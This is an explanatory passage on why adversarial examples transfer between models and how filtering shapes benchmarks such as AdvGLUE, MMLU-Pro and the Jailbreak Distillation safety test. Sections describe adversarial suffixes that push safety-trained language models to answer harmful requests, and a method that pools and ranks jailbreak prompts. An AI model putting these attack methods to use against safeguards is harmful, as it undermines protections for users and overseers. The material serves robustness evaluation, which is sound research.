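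All eight differences are statistically significant. The second row matters most to anyone building a fixed set from fine-tuned models, because it suggests that later training doesn't remove all the weaknesses acquired in pretraining. The ranking also depends on the attack. Sharing training images hardly mattered under AutoAttack but mattered nearly as much as pretraining under CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much of the variation comes from the seed.

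They also applied the strict scoring method to all of a target's eligible sources together, counting an image as a success if any version of it fooled the target. The mean success rate was 96.37%. It was still 64.48% when they left out every source with the target's backbone and every source whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images. The rates were high even though most individual examples failed, because each image had many versions (at least 60 even after these exclusions) and different sources succeeded on different images.

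Those rates are upper bounds for an attacker who can't tell which version will work, and an attacker with a single try would do much worse. The rates also show an evaluator, who can run every version and keep the worst result, that a low average transfer rate is poor evidence of robustness.

### Language models

Language models fine-tuned from one base also share some weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested five versions of the same chat model, each fine-tuned on a different task, and found moderate but consistent transfer of adversarial prompts between them. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested two checkpoints of one classifier and found that largely the same kinds of attack worked best on both (rank correlation 0.95).

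In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied what predicts whether an adversarial suffix transfers. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually nonsense, added to a request to make the model answer it instead of refusing. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four safety-trained models and tried each suffix on requests other than the one it was made for. Similarity in meaning between the two requests predicted success only weakly. How far the suffix moved the model's internal state away from the direction associated with refusal predicted success much better.

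Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. The same internal measure helped predict which of Llama's suffixes would work on Qwen, but too few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama for the analysis to find anything. The evidence on transfer between models is therefore thinner than that on transfer between requests within one model, and the two models don't share a base. Still, it suggests that a test suite built on an easily fooled model may be too easy for other models.

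### Why examples transfer

Adversarial examples may fool more than one model because models learn the same fragile features. Ball and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Ilyas and others, which found that different image models tend to learn similar patterns. These patterns help the models classify ordinary images, but small changes to an image can disrupt them. If two models rely on the same pattern, an attack that disrupts it will make both fail.

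Fine-tuned models can get such patterns from their base model or from the task data. Mamede and colleagues favour this explanation for the effects of shared pretraining and shared training images, though they measured only transfer, not the features themselves. Yuan and colleagues found some evidence that text models pick up such patterns from the task data. For example, one word may happen to appear mostly in positive reviews and its synonym mostly in negative ones. Any model trained on those reviews may learn the difference, and an attack that swaps one word for the other can then fool many models.

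Another explanation is that different models may have similar decision boundaries, the borders in input space where a model's answer changes. A change to an input that crosses one model's boundary will then often cross the other's. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between different models' boundaries and found them close together in every kind of direction they tried, including harmless ones. They also constructed cases where transfer fails, so closeness on ordinary data doesn't guarantee transfer.

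The two accounts are compatible, since models that use the same features are likely to draw similar boundaries. Nasr and colleagues tested the second account by fine-tuning a copy of Magika so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the original's. The copy stayed accurate, but examples made on it transferred less well. This drop in transfer shrank once the attacker trained more copies in the same way.

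### Stopping at the first flip

Neither explanation by itself accounts for what Si and colleagues found with reseeded copies of a model. The copies shared pretraining and training data, so they should have learned similar features and boundaries, yet about four-fifths of TextFooler's examples on IMDB failed to transfer. The point at which the attack stops may explain this.

Let $m_f(x')$ be model $f$'s score for the correct label on a text $x'$ minus its highest score for a wrong one. The model is right if this margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. An attack such as TextFooler changes words until $m_f(x')$ drops below zero and then stops, because it has succeeded and further changes would only damage the text. The result lies just on the wrong side of $f$'s boundary. A reseeded copy $g$ has a slightly different margin,

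$$m_g(x') = m_f(x') + d(x'),$$

where $d(x')$ is the disagreement between the two models. If $m_f(x')$ is barely negative, even a small positive disagreement leaves the copy with the right answer. The disagreement will also tend to be positive, because the attack chose words for their effect on $f$, and some of that effect comes from quirks that $g$ lacks.

Suppose the source and the copy both have a margin of 6 on a clean review, and the attack stops when the source's margin reaches −0.2, a drop of 6.2. If the same swaps have 80% as much effect on the copy, its margin drops by about 5, to 1, and it still gives the right answer. If the attack had continued until the source's margin was −3, the copy's margin would have dropped by 7.2, to −1.2, and the example would have transferred. The two models respond very similarly in both cases, and only the stopping point differs.

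Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested this idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained two networks on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. Their attack tries to reduce

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's score for label $i$ and $t$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack gains nothing by going further once the wrong label has caught up with its nearest rival. With a larger $\kappa$, it continues until the wrong label leads by that amount. The transfer rate rose steadily as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20 and then levelled off at nearly 100%. A second target, trained with a defence known as defensive distillation, needed $\kappa = 40$ for the same result.

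This is strong evidence for the stopping-point explanation on simple images. However, to push the source model further into error, the attack generally has to change the image more, so an evaluator with a strict limit on changes may not be able to reach the margin at which most examples transfer. The problem is worse in text, because each additional synonym risks changing the meaning.

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) gives the same explanation for text. If a text starts near the source model's boundary, a transfer attack may stop as soon as that model changes its label, and the result may fail on the intended target. Si and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. In their tests of ordinary models, PWWS replaced a larger share of the words than TextFooler did (for example, 24% against 10% on IMDB with BERT), and its examples transferred better on both collections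 and with both base models. But this is only a correlation. Replacing more words may also have changed the meaning of more reviews, which would itself raise the apparent transfer rate.

The deepfake results also suggest that a larger margin helps examples transfer. CW-EOT, which requires a margin, had a transfer rate 12.31 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's. But it also requires the change to survive rotation and noise, and the study didn't separate the effects of the two requirements. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of attacks that vary the image at random during the search to avoid exploiting quirks of the source model. One of the first improved transfer markedly while losing only a little success on the source model, so a larger margin isn't the only way to get examples that transfer.

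Making examples on several models at once probably works for a related reason. To fool five reseeded copies, an attack can't rely much on a quirk of one copy and has to find changes that affect them all. The resulting example might still lie close to all five boundaries. This would explain why Nasr and colleagues came close to the success of a direct attack without changing more bytes. This explanation is an inference, because neither they nor Yuan and colleagues report how far their examples lay beyond the source models' boundaries.

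The stopping point can't fully explain how often examples transfer, since TextFooler stopped by the same rule on both of Si and colleagues' collections, yet roughly 55% of its examples transferred on SST-2 and only 21% on IMDB. The length of the texts may also matter. A sentence has few words to change, so attacks on two copies will often change the same ones, whereas a long review offers many combinations, and each copy may be weak against different ones. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) offers some support for this, as it found an adversarial example among the permitted versions of 89.9% of the IMDB texts it tested on BERT, but most texts withstood random substitutions more than 90% of the time. If the versions that fool a model are that rare, two models can each have plenty of them with little overlap. Nobody seems to have measured the overlap for reseeded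 copies.

A fairly easy direct test would be to repeat the IMDB experiment with the same reseeded copies, but continue the attack until the source model favours the wrong label by a set margin. People would check that the reviews kept their original sentiment. If the stopping point is the main cause, the copies' accuracy on the fixed set should fall steadily from 77% as the margin grows. If it stays high, the copies must be relying on different words, and a fixed set made from one copy would miss many of the others' weaknesses however large the margin.

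## How is a set compiled from examples that fool every model?

Many adversarial examples made on one source model don't fool another. A compiler who wants a fixed set to be hard for models that don't exist yet can keep only the examples that fool every source model. AdvGLUE, a 2021 test set for text classifiers, uses a strict transferability filter of this kind. Jailbreak Distillation, a 2025 method for testing the safety of language models, uses a looser version that ranks prompts by how many source models they defeat.

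### Building AdvGLUE

GLUE is a standard collection of language tasks on which models had overtaken people by 2021. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents adversarial versions of five of these tasks. SST-2 uses the single sentences from film reviews described earlier. In QQP, a model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. In MNLI and RTE, it judges whether one text follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a text answers a question.

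The set draws on 14 attack methods. Five change individual words, for example by misspelling them or swapping in synonyms, and three rephrase whole sentences. Two add distracting material, such as a random web address. The other four supply examples that people wrote, either one by one or as templates.

The word-changing attacks ran against three source models fine-tuned on GLUE: a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and an ensemble that combines the outputs of RoBERTa models. The resulting examples then went through three checks.

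1. An example made on one source model had to fool the other two as well.
2. If an attack had changed more than 15% of the words, the example was out. For rephrased sentences, Wang and colleagues kept those that an automatic measure scored as closest in meaning to the original.
3. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example. It stayed in only if at least four of them agreed and the majority label matched the original one.

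To qualify, workers had to label at least 85% of 20 ordinary examples correctly. Of the 100 who tried each task, between 33 and 70 passed.

The test set has 4,978 items. It is hidden, so developers submit their models to a server that runs the test, and only a small development set is public. Wang and colleagues did not apply the three checks to 1,760 of the items (about 35%), because they considered the distractions and the human-written examples already valid. Some of these are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because people wrote them from scratch, so there is no original input to compare them with.

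### Why keep only what transfers

Wang and colleagues argue that an example that fools all three source models exploits a bias the models share, and so reveals a more fundamental weakness than an example that fools only one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the examples made on one source model exploit a shared weakness and fool any other model 90% of the time, while the other half exploit a quirk of the source model and fool any other model 20% of the time. Without a filter, an example has a 55% chance of fooling a new model.

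Now suppose the compiler starts with 1,000 examples and keeps those that also fool two more source models. About 500 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 405 of the examples that exploit shared weaknesses remain, but only 500 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 20 of those that exploit quirks. Examples of shared weaknesses now make up 95% of the set, and the chance of fooling a new model rises to about 87%. The filtered set is a much harder test with fewer than half as many examples, so people have fewer to check.

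The calculation assumes that a quirk of one source model is no more likely to appear in another source model than in a new model. That is doubtful for AdvGLUE, whose three source models are BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble built from RoBERTa. An example that exploits a quirk of RoBERTa has a good chance of fooling the ensemble too, which leaves only BERT to screen it out. More varied source models would screen out more of the examples that rely on quirks, but would also leave fewer examples overall. Even a well-chosen filter can distort scores and rankings, because it changes which inputs stay in the test.

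### What the annotators rejected

Wang and colleagues report that at least four of five annotators agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the generated examples. They conclude that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled people, but their figures don't support that, because the automatic checks had removed most of the examples before any annotator saw them. The table shows what happened to every 100 word-level examples that had fooled their source model, averaged over the five attacks.

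| Task | Failed to transfer | Too many words changed | Rejected by annotators | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 13.6 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 9.5 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 5.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |

The filter discards an example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa, even if it is valid. The fairer figure is the share of examples that annotators rejected out of those they saw, which was between 53% and 71% depending on the task. Annotators would have rejected some of these even without an attack, since the majority vote of the qualified workers matched the official label on only 85% of ordinary MNLI examples, and on 90% to 95% for the other tasks.

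Even so, the rejection rate is very high for examples that had already passed two checks. The transferability filter is probably part of the reason. If a swap turns a positive review into a negative one, every competent model will change its answer, and the filter will count this as a success against all three. It therefore favours both examples whose correct label has changed and those that exploit a shared weakness, without distinguishing between them. Anyone who compiles a set with such a filter and doesn't have people read the results may end up with many wrong labels.

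Annotators rejected misspellings much less often than synonyms. On SST-2, they rejected about 22% of the examples they saw from TextBugger, which makes typing errors, and about 63% of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. Typing errors are the largest group of word-level items in the test set, 933 out of 2,546.

Wang and colleagues also report that human accuracy on the curated examples averaged between 85% and 92% across the tasks. They calculated it by comparing one randomly chosen annotator's answer with the majority label. But they had kept only examples on which at least four of five annotators agreed, so a random annotator would be expected to match the majority at least 80% of the time. The reported accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a new group of readers would do.

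### Scores on AdvGLUE

Every model did poorly in the 2021 results. BERT's average fell from 85.76 on ordinary GLUE to 33.68 on AdvGLUE, and even DeBERTa, which scored highest on AdvGLUE, fell from 92.67 to 60.86. ELECTRA, which had the highest score on ordinary GLUE, fell from 93.16 to 41.69. Training methods meant to make models robust helped little. One method, SMART, raised RoBERTa's AdvGLUE average from 50.21 to 53.71 but lowered BERT's to 30.29.

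Critics of tests built this way had objected that a model could top the ranking just by making different mistakes from the source models. Wang and colleagues defend the filter by citing ELECTRA's fall. They argue that ELECTRA was not a source model and had different pretraining data, yet scored below RoBERTa, so the examples must exploit weaknesses that different designs share.

ELECTRA's low average is thin evidence that the filter finds weaknesses common to all designs, because it comes from one model doing very badly on two tasks. ELECTRA scored 23.03% on RTE, where guessing would give about 50%, and between 14% and 21% on the two parts of MNLI, where guessing would give about a third. It matched or beat RoBERTa on SST-2, QNLI and QQP.

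The filter also doesn't fully explain the low scores, because models often did worse on the unfiltered items. DeBERTa got 57% to 75% right on the groups of filtered examples, but only 47% on the distractions and 23% to 54% on the groups of human-written examples. BERT got 32% to 46% on the filtered groups and 11% to 24% on the rest. The drop from GLUE to AdvGLUE therefore partly reflects harder material, which the models might have got wrong even without an attack.

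Later language models do better. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), in *aiXamine*, tested DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and ChatGPT-4o, whose averages over the five tasks were between 71% and 77%. These are not directly comparable with the 2021 scores, because the 576 test items appear to come from the public development set, whose size fits the scores, and not from the hidden test set. Accuracy also varied between tasks, with ChatGPT-4o getting 90% of the RTE items right but only 50% of the MNLI ones.

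On AdvGLUE++, a larger successor with 38,054 items, the same four models averaged between 54% and 58%. Deniz and colleagues don't compare these results with scores on the original texts, so it isn't clear how many of the errors the changes caused. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, handles this better by scoring each model on the drop in accuracy between the original texts and their altered versions in AdvGLUE++, so a text that a model gets wrong in both versions doesn't add to the drop.

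A low score on such a set may also have nothing to do with robustness. In the *aiXamine* comparison, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on another model's reasoning got 0% on both SST-2 and RTE. Each has only two labels, so random guessing would get about half right. The most likely explanation is that the model didn't give its answers in a form the scoring program recognised.

Because the development set has been public since 2021, newer models may have seen the answers in training. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models for this effect on ordinary GLUE and on ANLI, which supplied some of AdvGLUE's human-written items. They damaged the inputs, for example by shuffling the words or removing all the nouns, and found no link between a model's exposure to the data and its performance on the damaged inputs. They argue that good results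 on such inputs come mostly from shortcuts in the datasets and reflect the benchmark more than the model. This somewhat eases the worry about memorisation, but the damaged inputs were not chosen to fool models, as adversarial examples are.

The four models that *aiXamine* compared are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their scores don't show how hard AdvGLUE would be now. Work on newer models has used other benchmarks. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests GPT-5.4 among other models, makes word-level changes to four benchmarks of reading, common sense and mathematics.

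### Jailbreak Distillation

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) turned existing jailbreak attacks into a fixed set of prompts.

1. They took 200 harmful requests, which they call seed goals, from HarmBench, an existing safety benchmark.
2. They ran four published attack methods on every goal against four small source models (two versions of Llama, one of Gemma and one of OLMo) and pooled the resulting prompts.
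3. They gave the prompts in the pool to the source models, and a judge program decided whether each response achieved the original goal. The number of source models that a prompt defeated became its score, from zero to four.
4. They used these scores to choose 500 prompts, which then stayed the same for every model tested.

They built a second set the same way from four multi-turn attacks. Its prompts include the source model's replies, so the tested model receives a finished conversation in which another model gave the earlier answers.

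Unlike AdvGLUE's filter, this procedure has no fixed pass mark. A prompt that defeats three of the four source models can still be included if too few defeat all four. The procedure also has no step in which people read the selected prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that their judge agrees well with people, but ranking by success would still favour any prompts whose responses the judge tends to misclassify as harmful.

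### Four ways to choose 500 prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared three selection rules with a random choice from the pool. Ranking by success selects the prompts that defeated the most source models, regardless of goal. "Best per goal" selects the most successful prompt for each goal, then repeats this with the remaining prompts until the set is full. The combined rule selects the most successful prompt for each goal, then fills the remaining 300 places by success alone.

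They judged the resulting sets by four measures, using ten models that had played no part in building them.

- Effectiveness is the attack success rate over all prompts in the set, averaged over the tested models.
- Separability is the share of pairs of models whose success rates have 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap. A high figure means that the set can usually tell two models apart.
- Versatility is the share of the 200 goals that at least one prompt achieves on a given model, averaged over the models.
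- Coverage is the share of goals for which the set contains any prompt at all.

The table gives the results (%) for the single-prompt attacks.

| Selection rule | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 95.0 |
| Ranking by success | 81.8 | 71.1 | 66.9 | 77.5 |
| Best per goal | 73.3 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 100.0 |
| Combined | 80.3 | 75.6 | 81.0 | 100.0 |

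The random and ranked sets come from the same pool and are the same size, so the 28.7-point difference in effectiveness is due to selection alone. It shows that prompts that defeat several source models are more likely to defeat others, which is the rationale for the filter. AdvGLUE provides weaker evidence for this because it gives no scores for new models on the discarded examples.

But the ranked set was worse at separating models. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, it separated 32, compared with 39 for the random set. When almost every prompt works on almost every model, the success rates bunch together near the top. Gemma 2 27B, for example, had a success rate of 90.2% on the ranked set, Llama 3.1 70B 93.8% and Gemma 3 12B 97.4%. An evaluator who wants to know which of two models is safer may learn more from a set that is easier to resist.

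Ranking by success also left 45 of the 200 goals without a prompt. The resulting set was almost the same as the random set in versatility, even though its prompts succeeded far more often, so the extra successes mostly repeated goals that the random set could already achieve. The combined rule looks like the better choice for most purposes, because it covered every goal and raised versatility to 81.0%, while effectiveness was only 1.5 points lower than with ranking by success.

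Effectiveness and separability do not always trade off. For multi-turn attacks, the combined rule had the highest effectiveness (78.1%) and the highest separability (80.0%), while random choice scored 46.0% and 68.9%. Ranked sets can be too strong to separate models well, but random sets can also be too weak to do so.

### Does the set favour the source models' relatives?

Zhang and colleagues then tried the ranked set on 13 models that weren't used to build it, including larger and newer ones. For ten of them, the attack success rate was higher than the average for the four source models. They state that the rate was above 60% for every model, including OpenAI's o1. However, their check for bias gives a rate of only 7.0% for Llama3-8B-RR, a version of Llama 3 trained with a defence against jailbreaks. A low rate on a fixed set doesn't show how well the model would resist a new attack.

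Zhang and colleagues checked whether the set is unfairly hard for models related to the source models. They removed both Llama models from the sources, rebuilt the set and retested two other Llama models. The success rate went from 93.8% to 93.6% on Llama 3.1 70B, and from 7.0% to 5.6% on Llama3-8B-RR. Removing Gemma lowered the rates on two larger or newer Gemma models by 1.6 and 0.6 percentage points. Only one of the four models changed rank, by one place. They concluded that there was no evidence of significant bias towards the source families.

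That is reasonable for these models, but the check is weak. Three of the four success rates were above 90%, which left little room for the set to be unfairly hard. All four rates fell slightly, which could have been due to a small bias or to the set being made with fewer source models. Zhang and colleagues found separately that adding source models makes a set more effective. They could have distinguished the two explanations by showing whether the rates for unrelated models fell as much.

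The rankings were fairly stable when the set was built differently. Doubling its size reversed the order of one of the 45 pairs of models, and removing a source family reversed two or three. Even a new set that shared no prompts with the original reversed only four. But a stable ranking can still be wrong about how models compare under direct attacks if every version of the set misses the same weaknesses.

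None of the four measures compares a model's result on the set with its result under a fresh attack. The comparison includes individual jailbreak attacks, labelled "dynamic", whose effectiveness ranged from 48.6% to 69.9%. But those attacks also ran on the source models, and the tested models received the saved prompts. The results therefore show that a selected fixed set is harder than an unselected one, but not how close either comes to a direct attack. Zhang and colleagues say that their method does not replace red-teaming, in which people or programs search for failures in the particular model under test.

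## How does filtering change scores and rankings?

When the people compiling a set keep only the examples that fool every source model, all models tend to score lower on it, and the source models score lowest. The ranking can also change, and wrong labels can make up a larger share of the set. An invented example shows that all of this can happen even though the models stay the same.

### A pool of 1,000 texts

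Suppose someone compiling a fixed test set has 1,000 altered texts, each made from a different input. Of these, 200 exploit a weakness that most models share, and each fools any one model with probability 0.9. The other 800 each fool any one model with probability 0.3. For each text, the models' results are independent of each other.

The compiler keeps the texts that fool all three source models. On average, 200 × 0.9³ = 145.8 of the texts that exploit the shared weakness remain, along with 800 × 0.3³ = 21.6 of the others, for a total of about 167.

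A new model fails on 180 + 240 = 420 of the 1,000 texts, so it scores 58% on the full pool. On the filtered set, it fails on about 138 of the 167 texts and scores 18%. The source models also score 58% on the full pool, but they score 0% on the filtered set by construction.

We can now add a model related to one source model, perhaps another fine-tuned from the same base. On a random half of the texts, it is right exactly when that source model is, and on the rest its results are independent. In the filtered set, it scores zero on the half where its results follow the source model's and about 18% on the other half.

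| Model | Full pool | Filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated new model | 58% | 18% |
| Relative of a source model | 58% | 9% |
| Each source model | 58% | 0% |

The models do equally well on the full pool, but the filtered set makes the unrelated model look twice as robust as the relative.

Filtering also makes wrong labels more common. Suppose 20 of the 200 texts that fool most models do so only because their labels are wrong. About 15 of them pass the filter, so their share rises from 2% of the pool to 9% of the filtered set.

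If the labels are correct, the new model's robust accuracy on the 1,000 original inputs is at most 86%, because it failed on 138 of them, and it could be as low as zero. Its 18% score neither estimates nor bounds that accuracy. Calculating the 86% limit requires knowing how many inputs the compiler started with.

### Filtering by one model at a time

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured these effects with 18 pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. It used four datasets: MNLI and SNLI, which test textual entailment, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which test common sense with multiple-choice questions. The items were ordinary ones that nobody had altered to fool a model.

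They filtered each dataset with an algorithm called AFLite, using one of the 18 models at a time as the filtering model.

1. They fine-tuned the filtering model on a small part of the training data and used it to turn each item into a list of numbers.
2. They trained many weak classifiers on random parts of the training data in this form.
3. They removed the test items that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few items dropped out.

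They then fine-tuned all 18 models separately on the full training data and tested them on the examples left after filtering. So no model was tested on a set filtered by the same fine-tuned copy, though it could share a pretrained base with the filtering model.

Stronger filtering models generally produced harder sets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after a large DeBERTa model had filtered it. Random guessing would score about 33%. Scores fell less on the commonsense tests, where most models stayed far above chance.

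The ranking depended on which model did the filtering. On the commonsense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but on MNLI and SNLI, filtering with a strong model greatly distorted the order. Models did especially badly on sets filtered by their own base model. None rose in the ranking, and all fell several places except the weakest, which had no room to fall.

Phang and colleagues also looked at the labels that five people had given each MNLI and SNLI item. The stronger the filtering model, the less these people agreed about the items that remained. They agreed strongly on the items removed in the first round, whichever model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In any of these cases, a comparison between models depends on the items whose labels people dispute most.

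Phang and colleagues ran a smaller test on ANLI, whose writers saw immediately whether a model had got each new item wrong. That model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned models on MNLI and SNLI and tested them on the two later rounds. Most scored at about chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. A model that had learned nothing would have scored at chance, so the most likely explanation is that the writers had selected items that RoBERTa-Large got wrong. A below-chance score doesn't prove this kind of selection on its own, because ELECTRA scored below chance on parts of AdvGLUE without having been a source model.

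This work differs from a transferability filter because its main experiments filtered ordinary items, not altered ones, and used one filtering model at a time. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several filtering models might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but they don't expect it to solve the problem of disputed labels, which appeared with every filtering model they tried.

### Is the new ranking just noise?

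A ranking can be unstable even when the filter is fair. Phang and colleagues point out that a harder set leaves more models guessing, and the order of models that guess is random. After strong filtering, all the models' MNLI scores lay between about 35% and 45%. On a set of 500 items, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so many of the changes in rank could be due to chance.

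Li (*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, 2026) tested this explanation on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU collection of exam questions. MMLU-Pro's compilers dropped every MMLU question that more than four of a panel of eight models answered correctly, then reviewed the rest. Li compared 75 language models on all the MMLU questions and on those kept in MMLU-Pro. Five of the models had been on the panel, and the other 70 were not derived from any panel member.

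Filtering changed the order of 261 of the 2,775 pairs of models, compared with 16 to 39 pairs for random sets of the same size. Most of the changes involved models scoring close to chance. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, where guessing gives 25%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, within the range for random sets. Li chose the 30% cut-off after seeing the results, but the results still support the view that much of the reordering was noise.

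Difficulty didn't explain all of the changes in ranking. Li also drew random sets matched to the kept questions on subject mix, estimated difficulty and position of the correct answer. Among models not derived from the panel, 113 of 1,191 pairs changed order on the kept questions, compared with 46 to 63 on the matched sets. The matched sets were still slightly easier, so difficulty could also account for some of the remaining difference.

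The argument from guessing applies less well to adversarial examples, because an alteration can push a model towards a particular wrong answer, so scores needn't settle at chance. On the filtered parts of AdvGLUE, the scores of BERT and DeBERTa still differed widely. But scores can end up close together when nearly every attack succeeds, as they did with Jailbreak Distillation's ranked prompts.

Filtering can change the order of closely matched models even when it doesn't select for difficulty. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) reports an experiment using items on which equally able models from different families performed similarly. On four of five benchmarks, closely matched models changed places more often with these items than with comparable random selections, while the overall rankings stayed stable.

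### Why a model's own vote can't help it

Li proved that a panel member's own vote can't raise its score on the questions that the panel keeps. MMLU-Pro's rule, for example, drops a question when at least five of the eight models answer it correctly. If exactly four of the other seven do, the eighth model's answer decides whether the question stays, and a correct answer removes it. A model's vote can therefore remove only questions that it gets right.

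To state this exactly, let $H$ be the set that the panel keeps with model $m$ as a member, and $H'$ the set it keeps with an outside model in $m$'s place. Suppose $e$ questions are only in $H$ and $l$ questions are only in $H'$. Model $m$ must have failed all $e$ and passed all $l$. If it scores $s$ on $H$ and $s'$ on $H'$, then

$$s' - s = \frac{e\,s' + l\,(1-s')}{|H|} \ge 0.$$

The result holds for any panel and any pass mark, as long as filtering and scoring use the same answers. A transferability filter is the extreme case. It removes every example that even one source model answers correctly, so every source model scores zero.

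A model may score above zero when retested on questions it previously failed, because its answers vary from run to run. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe this effect in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert questions chosen after rejecting those that leading models could answer. They call the models' low scores "partially by design" and warn against reading small rises near zero as progress.

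Li used archived results from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, to measure how many points a model loses when its own vote is counted. With randomly chosen panels, the loss was 4.07 points for a panel of eight and 0.39 for a panel of 96. On MMLU, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

Retesting the model removes only part of the disadvantage. When Li filtered BigCodeBench using answers to one prompt format and scored the models on another, about a third of the disadvantage remained. The model's weaknesses on a task partly carried over to the new format, just as an adversarial example can transfer between two fine-tuned copies of a model.

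Filtering also slightly lowers the scores of models related to those used as filters. Li compared eight-model panels that had four models from one family, such as Qwen, with panels that had only one. Models from that family that were outside the panels scored 0.66 points lower on the sets filtered by the panels with four, relative to similar models from other families. This is a much smaller effect than the drop of several places that Phang and colleagues found, probably because they filtered with a single model. AdvGLUE may be closer to their case, since it had only three source models and two were built on RoBERTa.

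Four of the eight models on MMLU-Pro's panel came from the Llama 2 line. When Li added 79 models derived from panel members to the comparison, 36 pairs changed order by more than sampling error could explain. In each of those 36 pairs, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama 2. This is consistent with a bias against models related to the panel, but the compilers' later review also changed the set, so the panel may not be the only cause.

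Filtering tasks by current models' scores is still common. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) found that leading models did too well on its original 599 tasks, so it kept the groups of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest average scores. Comparisons between these three models and others should take this selection into account.

A filter can also favour the models used to do the filtering. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps harmful questions that at least two of five model families refuse to answer. The test counts refusal as success, so the filter might raise those families' scores. *JMedEthicBench* compares 15 models from the filtering families with three others. Two of the filtering families scored higher than the outside models, which the paper attributes to those two families' strong safety training. That may be right,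 but results on the filtered questions can't show whether the two families would have had the same lead on the excluded questions.

### How wrong labels build up

A filter raises the share of wrong labels whenever it removes correctly labelled items faster than mislabelled ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the formula

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels before filtering, $c$ the share of mislabelled items that survive, $f$ the share of all items that survive, and $\theta$ the share of wrong labels afterwards. In the 1,000-text example, this is 0.02 × 0.729 / 0.167, or about 9%.

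Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which people have relabelled twice. According to the relabelling that Guo mainly used, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the photographs that one standard classifier got wrong. Among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong, it was 61%, leaving out those on which the annotators could not decide. Only 11% of these were correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no classifier gave a correct answer, which is the kind of picture a compiler of a hard set would want.

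ImageNet had many wrong labels before any filtering, but other unfiltered sets contain them too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. A strict filter can raise that share enough to make it a serious problem.

Expert questions have the same weakness. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to the official scoring, GPT-5.6-Sol had failed 98 of them on every attempt. Physicists found that the question or its reference answer was at fault in 86 cases, the grading program in four and the model in eight. Removing the faulty questions left 116 of the original 202, and the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

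OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a similar audit of programming tasks that people had already checked. The audit covered the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. The people who compiled the set hadn't filtered it by model failures, but the audit did, and the faults were concentrated in the tasks it selected.

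Careful human selection after filtering may prevent wrong labels from building up. For ImageNet-A, people chose clear pictures of single objects from photographs that a classifier had got wrong. In Guo's check, one annotator who couldn't see the models' answers judged 10% of the ImageNet-A labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. When Guo applied a similar filter to ImageNet photographs without the human step, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. AdvGLUE's annotators also worked after the filter.

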